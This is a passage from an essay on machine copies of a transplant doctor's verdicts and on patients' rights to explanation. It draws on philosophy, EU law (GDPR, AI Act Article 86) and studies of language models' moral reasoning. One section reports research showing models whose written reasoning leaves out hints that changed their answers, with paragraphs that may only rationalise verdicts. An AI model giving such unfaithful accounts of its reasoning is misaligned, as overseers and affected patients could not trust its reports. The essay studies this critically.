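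Amir does still learn something from the verdict. People facing a hard choice often ask what a dead parent or an old teacher would have said, and they give weight to the answer because of who that person was. If a colleague who had worked with Ruth for years told Amir, "She would have gone for A," he would be right to look at A's file again. The copy can give him the same information, perhaps more accurately. But the colleague could add that Ruth would have hated making this choice, or that she might have refused to choose until she had spoken to A's doctor. The copy prints only "A", so Amir can't tell whether she would have been certain or in despair.

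## What do the people affected by an unexplained decision lose?

Amir can at least go back to the files. Patient B, a father of three who has waited a year, gets only a letter in which the hospital tells him that a computer system compared him with another patient and chose the other one. He is still on the list, so the copy will compare him with someone else when the next kidney arrives.

Suppose the copy is the adding program, which gives one point per year of waiting and one per dependent. A scored seven, having waited seven years with no dependents. B scored four.

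### What B can't do

B may have lost because of a clerical error. He spent four years on dialysis at another hospital, and when he moved, a clerk counted his wait from the day he arrived. His real wait of five years would have given him eight points, enough to get the kidney. Amir had no reason to doubt the form. B would have spotted the error at once, but nobody has told him that the program uses waiting time or what figure it had for him.

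Even if the figures are right, B may object to how the program weighs them. It counts each child as equal to one year on the waiting list, and he might argue that three children who could lose their father should count for more than three years of waiting. He may be wrong, but he can't make that argument without knowing how the program weighs children against years.

He may also need to know why a fact counts at all. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied for low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people with the same evidence would have done nothing, because a non-expert can't easily see that a test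 or a credit score is a bad measure without knowing what it is supposed to measure. If B learned only that his short working hours had counted against him, he might take this as a judgment on his usefulness and give up. If he also learned that Ruth treats short hours as a sign of a poor recovery, he could reply that he works part-time to look after his children.

B also can't find out what would improve his chances next time. If the copy counts obesity, he could try to lose weight, but without knowing this he might spend a year changing something that makes no difference. This loss is smaller for kidneys than for bank loans, since B can't accumulate waiting time any faster and his result also depends on which patients he is compared with. Telling people what counts can backfire if, for example, a sick man takes on extra shifts because the program rewards working hours. Vredenburgh proposes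 telling people what generally brings about the outcome the rule is meant to promote, such as a transplant that lasts, so that they don't aim for a stand-in instead.

Finally, B can't talk to anyone who can explain the decision. Vredenburgh quotes an Indiana state senator on what happened when the state automated welfare decisions. People got notices saying "failure to cooperate", and they could no longer ring a caseworker to ask which signature was missing. B can ring the hospital, but whoever answers can only confirm what the copy printed.

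The hospital could remedy some of these losses without remedying the others. If it showed patients their own records before running the copy, B could correct an error in his recorded waiting time without learning anything about the weights. The check would have to come first because a donor kidney lasts only a day or two outside the body, and A will have it long before anyone hears B's appeal.

### Is B owed reasons if A was the right choice?

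So far, B has needed reasons because something might have gone wrong or might go differently next time. But on some moral theories, the hospital owes B an explanation even if his record was accurate, the weights were sensible and A was the right person to get the kidney.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an action is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object on their own behalf, so the hospital can't answer B just by adding up the benefits to everyone else. But Scanlon's test depends on whether the hospital *could* justify its choice to B, and doesn't obviously require anyone to do so. If B couldn't reasonably reject a principle that puts patients with dangerously long waits first, the choice of A was justifiable to him even though nobody has justified it.

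B can apply the same test to the hospital's silence. He can object to any principle that lets a hospital pass him over for a life-saving operation without ever telling him why. The hospital would then need a reason for its silence strong enough to answer his objection. The cost of explaining might be such a reason, though a short letter costs little compared with a transplant.

Rainer Forst, a German political philosopher, treats giving reasons as more basic. In *The Right to Justification*, he argues that people have a right to reasons for the norms and institutions they live under, and that respecting someone as a person includes recognizing that they are owed reasons. The reasons must be reciprocal, which means nobody may claim a privilege they would deny to others or simply assume that others share their values. They must also be general, so that nobody affected is left out.

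On this view, the hospital can wrong B by not giving him reasons, even when the verdict is right. Forst's demand for reciprocity also rules out the most natural reply for a hospital with a copy, that Ruth would have chosen A. B has no reason to accept Ruth's values as his own, so he needs a reason that concerns A and himself. However, Forst is mainly interested in norms and institutions, and the hospital might satisfy him by publicly justifying its general policy, without writing to each patient.

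Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on what people can do with one. She calls this *informed self-advocacy*, a group of abilities that includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. These abilities matter most in institutions where some people have power over others who can't avoid dealing with them, such as patients who need a kidney. Vredenburgh argues that the right exists because people need explanations to protect their interest in informed self-advocacy, the threat to that interest is real, and the burden of providing explanations is tolerable by Scanlon's test.

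To limit the burden of explanation, she asks only that the hospital give B a general description of the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, without reconstructing how it reached this particular decision. Her example is an Australian program that looked for welfare fraud by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work, who had earned nothing in some of the weeks when they claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their notices were wrong without knowing how the program had handled their own case.

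Vredenburgh also proposes giving people free experts to help them. An advocate who works with many patients could notice that several who had transferred from other hospitals were missing years of their records, a pattern no single patient could see.

Ruth's copy poses a difficulty because nobody wrote its rule. Vredenburgh points out that engineers can fit a simpler, readable model to an opaque program and check that the two give the same outputs on new cases. That might show the hospital that the copy counts one child as equal to one year of waiting, but it wouldn't show why this is fair. Ruth or the committee would have to supply a reason, and they may find they don't believe it.

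Vredenburgh thinks the right sometimes rules out an opaque process when no simple description of it is accurate enough. She is stricter when the stakes are high and the process hands out harms or entitlements, and more lenient when it hands out benefits. A kidney doesn't quite fit either category. Nobody is entitled to a particular kidney, but a patient can die without one, so the stricter standard seems more appropriate. She also warns that explanations are no substitute for an appeals process. It is sometimes better, she adds, to make a good less scarce than to explain why someone went without it, and B would certainly benefit more from an increase in donors than from an explanation.

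### Lotteries, ballots and juries

*No right to an explanation* argues, on the contrary, that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. One could defend this by saying that the hospital owes B only a fair and accurate procedure, and that some fair procedures give no reasons.

If two patients have equally strong claims to a kidney, tossing a coin is a fair way to choose between them. The loser can't complain that nobody told him why he lost, because no fact about him made the difference. The hospital can still explain why it used a coin, and he can watch the toss.

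Unlike a coin toss, the copy's decision depended on facts about A and B, and B doesn't know which ones. The copy would also reject him for the same undisclosed reason every time he was compared with a patient like A, at least until his waiting time caught up. If a coin decided instead, he would lose to five such patients in a row only once in 32 times.

Voters don't give reasons either, and secret ballots protect them from bribes and threats. But the people who lose an election had votes of their own, whereas B has no seat on the committee. The copy doesn't need protection from anyone, and although Ruth might need it from angry relatives, the committee could protect her by giving reasons jointly without revealing who voted for whom.

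Juries are a closer comparison, because they decide one person's fate and, in English and American criminal trials, normally give no reasons. But a defendant hears the charge and the evidence, answers them in open court, and hears the judge tell the jury what it must find to convict. By the verdict, he knows most of what it could rest on, and he can usually appeal. If the hospital told B in advance which facts count and let him comment on his record, he would have much less to complain about if it then gave no reasons.

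The claim that the procedure is accurate is also weaker than it sounds, because B never agreed that Ruth's judgment should be the standard. If the hospital wants him to accept the result because Ruth is good at these decisions, it must explain what makes her good at them.

All of this also applies when people make unexplained decisions. If the committee has always voted by secret ballot and never explained itself, B was no better off before the copy arrived. Vredenburgh accepts this and thinks her argument applies equally to an opaque bureaucracy.

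### Who answers for a verdict Ruth never gave?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a *responsibility gap*. We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. Nobody fully predicts or controls a machine that changes its own behaviour through learning. Blaming the machine isn't fitting either, so there may be nobody to hold responsible.

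Sparrow, who later wrote about Adam and the ethicists' app, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought that if such a weapon attacked surrendering soldiers, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer for a decision neither made or controlled. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it can't suffer.

B has a similar list of people he could ask to answer for the decision. Ruth never compared him with A and might have chosen him. She can answer for the verdicts in her record and for letting the hospital use them. The developer can answer for how the copy was trained and tested, but has no opinion about A and B. The hospital's managers decided to use the copy without knowing what it would do in this case. Amir signed the form and could have overruled the copy, but he doesn't know why it printed "A".

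Matthias's argument is weaker for a copy that has stopped learning. Its builders could test it on thousands of invented pairs of cases before anyone uses it, and they would soon notice that it gives a child the same weight as one year of waiting. If they didn't check, they can be held responsible for that.

Others deny that there is any gap, because somebody chose to use the machine. A man who lends out a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail is responsible for the crash, even though he couldn't have said when it would happen. If the hospital uses the copy on 200 pairs a year and it differs from Ruth on 10% of them, the managers know that about 20 verdicts will differ from hers. They don't know which 20, but they have accepted that risk on the patients' behalf.

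This seems right about blame and compensation, but it doesn't give B everything he wants. The managers can tell him why they use the copy and why they think its error rate is acceptable. If he asks why A came before him, they can only repeat what the copy printed. To answer him, someone would have to read both files, decide whether A should come first, and stand behind their reasons, which is close to what Sparrow and Flenady mean by vouching. The copy would then be advising that person instead of making the decision.

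### What European law requires

If B lived in the European Union, he could invoke a ruling about a phone contract. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

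The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises its February 2025 judgment in case C-203/22. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

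For B, that could be a letter saying that the copy used his waiting time and number of dependents, and would have chosen him if his recorded wait had been more than four years. He would see the clerk's mistake immediately. He would also learn something about A's score, which depends on private medical records. The Court of Justice has ruled that if an organisation thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests on each side.

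The GDPR's duties on automated decisions might still apply to the hospital despite Amir's signature. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a separate right under the EU's AI Act. People can ask whoever uses certain high-risk AI systems for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even when a person like Amir makes the final choice, because the decision need only be based on the system's output.

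It is less clear whether the right covers decisions about who gets a kidney. It applies to systems in areas listed in an annex to the Act, and the closest is essential public and private services. That area includes decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare, but A and B are both eligible, and the copy only chooses between them.

Article 86 began to apply, along with most of the Act, on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament adopted amendments that postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems but didn't change Article 86. One of the postponed rules is Article 6(2), which classes the systems in the annex as high-risk. It now applies from 2 December 2027, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) confirms. Article 86 is therefore formally in force but may have little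 or nothing to apply to until then. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and a court could read them differently.

Some systems may stay exempt for longer. Under the amended Act, a system in use before the new date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make their high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030. Before the amendments passed, Laura Caroli, a former negotiator of the Act, warned that such systems might stay outside it indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). If the annex does cover kidney allocation, a private hospital that installed Ruth's copy in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might never owe B an explanation under Article 86.

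Neither law clearly demands a justification. The hospital could comply with the 2025 ruling by telling B truthfully that the copy had counted his short working hours against him, even if nobody could defend doing so. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that an adviser to the Court had read the GDPR as covering "the reasons for a certain result", but the reasons the copy produced a result may not justify it. The guidelines that call for saying why each category of data is relevant come closer to requiring a justification. The Court wants people to be able to challenge decisions, and the hospital may have to defend its grounds if B does so, but he has to start the challenge himself.

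### Would people accept the copy's decisions?

Experiments have generally found that people don't want machines to make moral decisions. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) tested a more limited role, in which the machine only upholds moral rules people have already settled. For example, it might check a clothing company's suppliers against a ban on forced labour. Across five studies, people rated AI more favourably than humans in this role, because they were less likely to suspect it of ulterior motives.

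This preference might favor a program that applied a published rule, such as priority after five years of waiting. It probably wouldn't favor Ruth's silent copy, since patients have no settled rule to compare its verdicts with. If patients did trust the copy because it has no motives of its own, they could be mistaken, since it would share Ruth's biases.

Nyilasy and colleagues mainly compared machines with humans and one role with another, so their results don't show whether giving reasons makes a machine's moral decisions more acceptable. Reuben Binns and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2018, in three experiments on automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. They varied the style of the explanation and asked people how just the decision was. The style affected their answers mainly when the same person could compare several styles.

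B will see only one letter. If it is polite and vague, he might find it fair and never learn that the clerk had left out four years of his wait.

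## Can reasons generated by the machine make good the loss?

Suppose the hospital replaces the machine that copies Ruth's verdicts with a language model that has learned from the same record and adds a paragraph of reasons to each verdict. Patient A has three dependents and has waited one year, while Patient B has no dependents and has waited seven. The model prints "B" and continues: "After seven years on dialysis, B is in growing danger. A's children matter a great deal, but A is early in treatment and will probably live to receive another offer." Amir and Patient A could argue with these reasons, which they couldn't do when the machine printed only a letter.

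The paragraph could still be a good argument for B and have nothing to do with why the model chose B. It could also describe the model's choice accurately but rely on a reason Ruth rejects. So the hospital has to ask whether the argument is good, whether it produced the verdict, and whether the reason is Ruth's.

### Is it a good argument?

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a judge in a typed conversation could tell a machine from a person. In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*, Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) described a *Moral Turing Test*, in which the conversation is about morality. The machine passes if judges identify it no more often than they would by guessing. This is close to the test that Moor preferred, and a copy that writes paragraphs can at least take it.

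Allen, Varner and Zinser saw two problems with the test. It rewards talking well, although some people act well but can't say much about why. A machine might also fail because its answers were noticeably better than a person's. They therefore considered a comparative version, in which judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine did and say which acted less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't pick it more often than the person.

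Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both ideas on GPT-4, now an old model. They asked 299 American adults to rate short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong, without saying who had written them. People rated GPT-4's passages above the human ones on almost every measure. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written some of them, people identified which ones more often than chance. So GPT-4 did well on the comparison but failed the original test, possibly because its passages were too good. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that it may have given more impartial and nuanced justifications than the people did. They note that passages by people trained in ethics would have made the test harder.

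*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) made a stronger comparison, between GPT-4o's advice and that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which a philosopher answers readers' dilemmas. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

As the word "perceived" in that title suggests, these ratings show only that readers find the machine's reasons convincing. That matters if the hospital wants patients to accept its letters, but it doesn't show that the reasons are good, because a reader who sees only a dilemma and a fluent answer may not notice what the answer has left out. The philosopher Joshua May told the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that talk of machines' moral expertise "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for".

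In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one test the models' verdicts, and 52 compare those verdicts with some reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers. Only 33 ask models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assess the quality of the reasoning. Seven use some form of Moral Turing Test. Often the most useful thing an adviser can say is that they need more information before judging, but only three papers check whether a model can tell when it does.

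### What happens when nobody points out what matters

The survey also found that nearly every test gives the model a short story in which the morally relevant facts already stand out. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much this helps. They asked six language models and some members of the public to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why each one matters, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each of the five tasks.

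The first experiment used twelve published stories. In one, a doctor in a war-torn country has enough medicine for only one of two patients, a young child and an elderly person. The story itself mentions that the child has a longer life ahead and that the older patient may have more family depending on them. On stories like this, no model did significantly worse than the public on any task, and four of the six were significantly better at picking out relevant features. GPT-4o did best on that task, with an estimated chance of about 58% that an assessor would prefer its answer to the human one.

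For the second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new stories, removed the morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than the public at picking out which details mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with about a 41% chance of being preferred. The models were no worse than people at the later steps of attaching reasons to those details and drawing a conclusion.

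In a longer version of the paper, Kilov and colleagues explain how the writer of a typical test story shows the reader what matters morally. The writer keeps only the details that matter, leaving out eye-catching ones that have no moral importance. The writer also uses words like "steal" or "save" and ends by asking what someone should do. Readers naturally assume that whatever remains in the story is there for a reason.

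The profiles Ruth sees are even tidier, since somebody has reduced each patient to a few facts. A copy that writes good paragraphs about those facts might write much worse ones about a patient's full medical file. If a nurse's note on page 40 records that B has been talking about stopping dialysis, the model has to identify the note as relevant before it can discuss it.

The size of the drop in the second experiment is hard to interpret because the stories were new as well as harder to read for moral content, and the models may have been trained on the published ones. The comparison also favoured the humans, since the researchers used the best of several human answers to each story but only each model's first. Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the same experiment. Perhaps they have no advantage on everyday cases, or perhaps the assessors, who were members of the public,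 didn't recognise it.

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Some of the same researchers have since tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and are more optimistic. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then repeated this after adding an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history. A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. The additions often changed how many features a model listed but had little effect on the lists' content.

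This stability doesn't show that the lists were right. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that produced the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable. The new study also doesn't repeat the harder part of the old one. It used the cases that scored highest for moral vocabulary, so the relevant facts probably still stood out amid the noise. It tests whether models miss an obvious moral fact among distractions, but B's nurse may have written her note in very flat language.

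Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that earlier tests underestimate models' moral knowledge. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of points that a good answer should cover. Ordinary answers from three leading models satisfied 68% to 72% of the checklists. When the models were asked to write checklists themselves, their lists captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content. In a further comparison of 100 dilemmas, points listed only by the eleven models tested outnumbered points listed only by the philosophers by more than two to one.

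So a model's paragraph may leave out considerations that the model could have listed if asked. The hospital could also ask for the list, and would probably get a decent one, since even a small, older model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, captured 86%. But a model that can list nearly all the considerations on both sides can also write a respectable argument for either patient. If it had printed "A", it could have written a paragraph emphasizing three children who might lose a parent. The quality of the argument for B is therefore poor evidence of why the model chose B.

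### Is it what produced the verdict?

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty the *facsimile problem*, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. It distinguishes producing acceptable moral answers (*moral performance*) from producing them on the basis of the considerations that make them acceptable (*moral competence*). The paper appeared in *Nature*, and its authors include May and researchers at Google DeepMind.

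Later papers describe the problem slightly differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) emphasises that the imitator lacks stable underlying commitments. Both problems are easier to test for than a lack of understanding. Researchers can check for reproduced patterns by using cases that are not in the model's training data, and for stable commitments by seeing whether it treats similar cases alike. Someone who agrees with Véliz that moral understanding requires feeling would say that neither check tests for that understanding.

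The UAB Reporter describes the tests that Haas and colleagues propose in their roadmap. Since models have been trained on the standard moral puzzles and the commentary on them, they want new questions designed to expose imitation. One example involves an artificial insemination that makes a man both a father and a half-brother. The article doesn't explain the example, but presumably a model that relied on familiar patterns would mistake this for incest. Haas and colleagues also want testers to reword questions and change their format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Testers should also vary both the details of a case that matter morally and those that don't. For example, a lie to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference.

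For Ruth's copy, it also matters whether the paragraph comes before or after the letter. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If the model prints "B" first, the verdict influenced the paragraph, but the paragraph can't have produced the verdict. If the paragraph comes first, it may have helped to produce the "B", or the outcome may have been settled before the model wrote a word. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting a model's written reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning.

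In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how often models leave out something that changed their answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint switched a model's answer to the option it suggested, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These models are now more than a year old and the questions were mostly factual, so the rates may not hold for a current model that judges kidney patients. But the study shows that a model can write out its reasoning before it answers and still leave out what changed its answer.

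Indirect evidence suggests that the same thing could happen with moral verdicts. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues found in 2026 that irrelevant emotional context can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. The eight newer models that listed features consistently were tested with emotional stories from the same study. Nobody has shown both effects in the same model. If a model did show both, a sad story about a stranger could change its verdict on A and B while the considerations it listed stayed the same, and a paragraph built from that list would be a rationalisation.

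The evidence has a large gap. Snoswell and colleagues report that none of the 69 papers they reviewed investigated whether models actually based their verdicts on the justifications they gave.

The hospital could test the paragraph's claim about B's long wait by altering the profiles, as it might with a silent copy. If the model still printed "B" after B's wait was cut to one year, the wait might still have mattered, because B may have been ahead on several counts. For example, if the probability of "B" fell from 0.95 with the seven-year wait to 0.55 with the one-year wait, the wait clearly mattered even though the verdict stayed the same. The hospital should therefore look at the probability, or run the model on the same pair a hundred times and count the verdicts.

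It should also change things that the paragraph doesn't mention. If the probability of "B" falls from 0.95 to 0.40 when someone swaps the order of the two patients on the form, the paragraph has left out something important, even if everything in it about dialysis is true. This second kind of test is harder to complete because the number of things a paragraph doesn't mention is unlimited.

People often can't accurately say what moved them either, so a paragraph that failed these tests might be no worse than Ruth's own explanation. But Ruth's colleagues can hold her to what she says. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification is valuable only if it expresses considerations that the agent would treat as equally binding in similar cases. So the hospital could also take the reason from Monday's paragraph, work out what it implies for the next fifty pairs, and check whether the model's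 verdicts follow it. If they don't, the hospital has told A something about B's case that it doesn't apply to later cases.

### Is it Ruth's reason?

Suppose the paragraph had instead said, "B works full-time and is likely to go on doing so, which suggests that B will recover well and look after the new kidney." A transplant doctor might think this a fair point, and tests might show that working hours did tip the model towards B. Ruth would also choose B, but she thinks working hours should play no part in the decision. If the hospital put this reason in a letter to A as an account of how Ruth decides, the letter would misrepresent her.

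A model that knows Ruth only through her verdicts has to get its reasons from elsewhere, most obviously from what it read in training. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) compared models' and people's judgments of real-life dilemmas and the values they appealed to. The models matched people well where most people agreed and badly where people were divided. They often invoked the same values as people but relied heavily on a narrower set. Prompting the models to consider a wider range of values greatly reduced the gap between them and people. But a wider range of values isn't the same as Ruth's values, and if she is in the minority on some question, a model without further guidance will probably defend her verdict with the majority's reasons.

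The wording of the question also affects the reasons a model gives. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on cases in which someone witnesses a crime, varying how serious the crime was and how close the witness was to the culprit. The models were asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether they would report it themselves. In one case, the witness's best friend had broken into a house. When asked what is right, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that the witness should report the friend, and wrote about theft and justice. When asked what people do, it answered that they don't report such a friend, and wrote about loyalty and betrayal. Across the six models, answers about what the model itself would do were much closer to answers about what is right than to predictions of what people do.

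The hospital could also ask its model "Who should get the kidney?" or "Whom would Ruth choose?" The answer to the first question may give reasons for the model's own standard view, while the answer to the second may describe what the model predicts will sway Ruth, including her tiredness or her brother. But the hospital wants the reason Ruth herself would give for choosing B. It would do better to ask for that directly and give the model some of her past explanations to work from, though it would still need to check the result with her.

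The simplest check is to show Ruth the paragraph and ask whether she agrees with it, but this is too easy to pass. The people Hall and colleagues tested in the park defended the opposite of positions they had taken, so Ruth may well accept any sensible argument for a choice she remembers making.

A better test would have Ruth judge forty new pairs and write down her reason for each verdict before the model produces anything. Some weeks later, she would see three paragraphs for each pair, all supporting her verdict. One would restate her own reason, one would give the model's, and one would give a colleague's. Someone would first rewrite all three in the same style, as Kilov and colleagues recommend for comparisons between people and machines, so that she couldn't judge them by their prose. She would then mark every paragraph she was willing to sign. If she marked the colleague's paragraphs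 as often as the model's, her approval of the model's would mean very little.

The hospital can also test a reason without showing it to Ruth. Suppose the reason in the model's paragraph is that B has waited longer, while Ruth's is that B's wait has become dangerous. Both reasons favour B in the original pair, but when neither patient has waited five years, only the model's reason still favours the one who has waited longer. If Ruth then picks the patient who has waited less, she probably doesn't care about the length of the wait in itself. The paragraph makes such a test easier to design because it states the rule to check.

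Ruth might also read the model's paragraph and say that she had never thought of its reason but finds it better than her own. The reason wouldn't have been hers all along, but she could adopt it from then on, defend it to Amir and apply it to the next pair. She would also be vouching for it, in Sparrow and Flenady's sense, which the model can't do. A machine-written reason can become a person's in this way, but only if that person reads it and has time to disagree.

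### Building the reasons into the decision

This checking is necessary because the reasons in the paragraph may not be the ones that produced the verdict. An alternative is to build a machine that reaches its verdicts from explicit reasons, so that it can report the ones it used. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, develops such a design.

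In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more. Dargasz objects that rewarding good outcomes, the obvious way to make such a program behave well, tends to build in one contested moral theory, on which only consequences count. This method also gives the program only a number to act on, whereas a person would have a reason.

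Her example is a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the river, and people already in the water, who will drown unless it rescues them. The robot has a separate reasoning unit that works with *default rules*, each of which links a morally relevant fact to an obligation and holds unless something more important overrides it. The unit follows a formal account of reasons by the philosopher John Horty. The robot's two rules are:

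δ₁: someone is in the water → rescue them

δ₂: someone is on the bridge → do not push them off

If someone is drowning and another person is blocking the bridge, the robot may be unable to attempt the rescue without pushing. The reasoning unit therefore also contains a ranking. If δ₁ ranks above δ₂, the robot has to carry out the rescue. Other parts of the program make the robot act on the unit's conclusions. They can enforce a prohibition, such as the one on pushing, by blocking the forbidden movements, but a task such as rescuing someone requires a network trained to do it.

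The robot doesn't start out with the right rules. When it goes wrong, a *moral judge*, which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it which reason it has missed. If it drives its package past a drowning man, the judge tells it that the man in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the unit adds δ₁ to its rules. The judge can correct the ranking in the same way.

Ruth's five-year rule fits this format easily:

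δ₁: only this patient has waited five years or more → choose this patient

δ₂: this patient has more dependents → choose this patient

With δ₁ ranked above δ₂, the program picks B from the original pair. It could then print, "B has waited more than five years and A has not, and this takes priority over A's dependents." That sentence would be true of the program, because those rules produced the verdict.

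Ruth could act as the moral judge. If the program passed over a patient whose health was failing fast after only three years on dialysis, she would mark the verdict as wrong and explain that "her decline was a reason to choose her". Many new rules would fit the correction alone, so her explanation supplies information that her record of verdicts lacks, namely which rule to add. This also does much to make the reasons hers, as long as she tells the program what she really cares about.

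Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, where it learned from feedback which obligations it had and acted on them. She also compared it with a program trained on separate rewards for moral behaviour and for delivering the package, and reports that the comparison showed the promise of the reason-based design. But she calls these initial tests, and they also revealed limitations in the design and shortcomings in her implementation.

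The moral judge in the experiments was itself a program with fixed rules, so the tests show only that the robot can pick up rules somebody has already written down. Ruth hesitates, changes her mind and sometimes gives a reason that wasn't the real one. A learner that adds a rule every time she speaks could end up with rules that contradict each other.

Someone also has to decide which facts the robot can recognise. "Someone is in the water" is ready for use as soon as the robot detects it, so the design does nothing to solve the problem that Kilov and colleagues found with plainly written stories. If "has been talking about stopping dialysis" isn't on the program's list of facts, no rule can use it.

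Ranking is a crude way to combine reasons. Dargasz discusses the objection that her framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. In Ruth's case, a wait of just over five years would outweigh any number of dependents, even if the kidney were very likely to fail in the patient who had waited. In a simple ranking, several weaker reasons also can't add up to outweigh a stronger one, though they did for the interviewee who counted points on each side. The builders could write a rule for each important combination, but the list would grow quickly, and a particularist would expect it never to be complete.

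Making a ranking explicit also doesn't show that it is right. Dargasz suggests that a robot that pushes someone off the bridge to save a drowning person is arguably reasoning soundly, if it has learned to put rescue first. Many people would disagree, as they do when someone proposes pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. The design at least makes the disagreement easy to find, because a critic can point to the ranking of δ₁ over δ₂ and ask the judge to defend it, instead of trying to infer it from hundreds of movements.

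Language models may be able to handle material that default rules can't. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a system that divides the work of giving moral advice among several models. One gives an initial judgment, another compares it with ethical principles, and others deal with conflicts between the two and evaluate the result. The system records every stage, so a user can trace how it reached its advice. It scored its own advice highly for justifiability and consistency, but these internal scores are weak evidence that the advice was good.

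Language models still write a record of this kind, and any stage could leave out what really drove the result. But a record in stages is easier to test than a single paragraph. The hospital could change the claim that B's wait is dangerous, rerun the later stages, and see whether the verdict changes.

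## When is a copy without reasons good enough?

Suppose a stroke leaves Ruth in a coma on a ventilator, and her doctors ask her daughter, Nora, whether to continue. Ruth left no *advance directive*, a document saying what treatment someone would want if they could no longer decide. Most people don't leave one, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and existing directives often fail to cover the actual situation. Nora could go by Ruth's best interests, or use substituted judgment and try to choose as Ruth would have.

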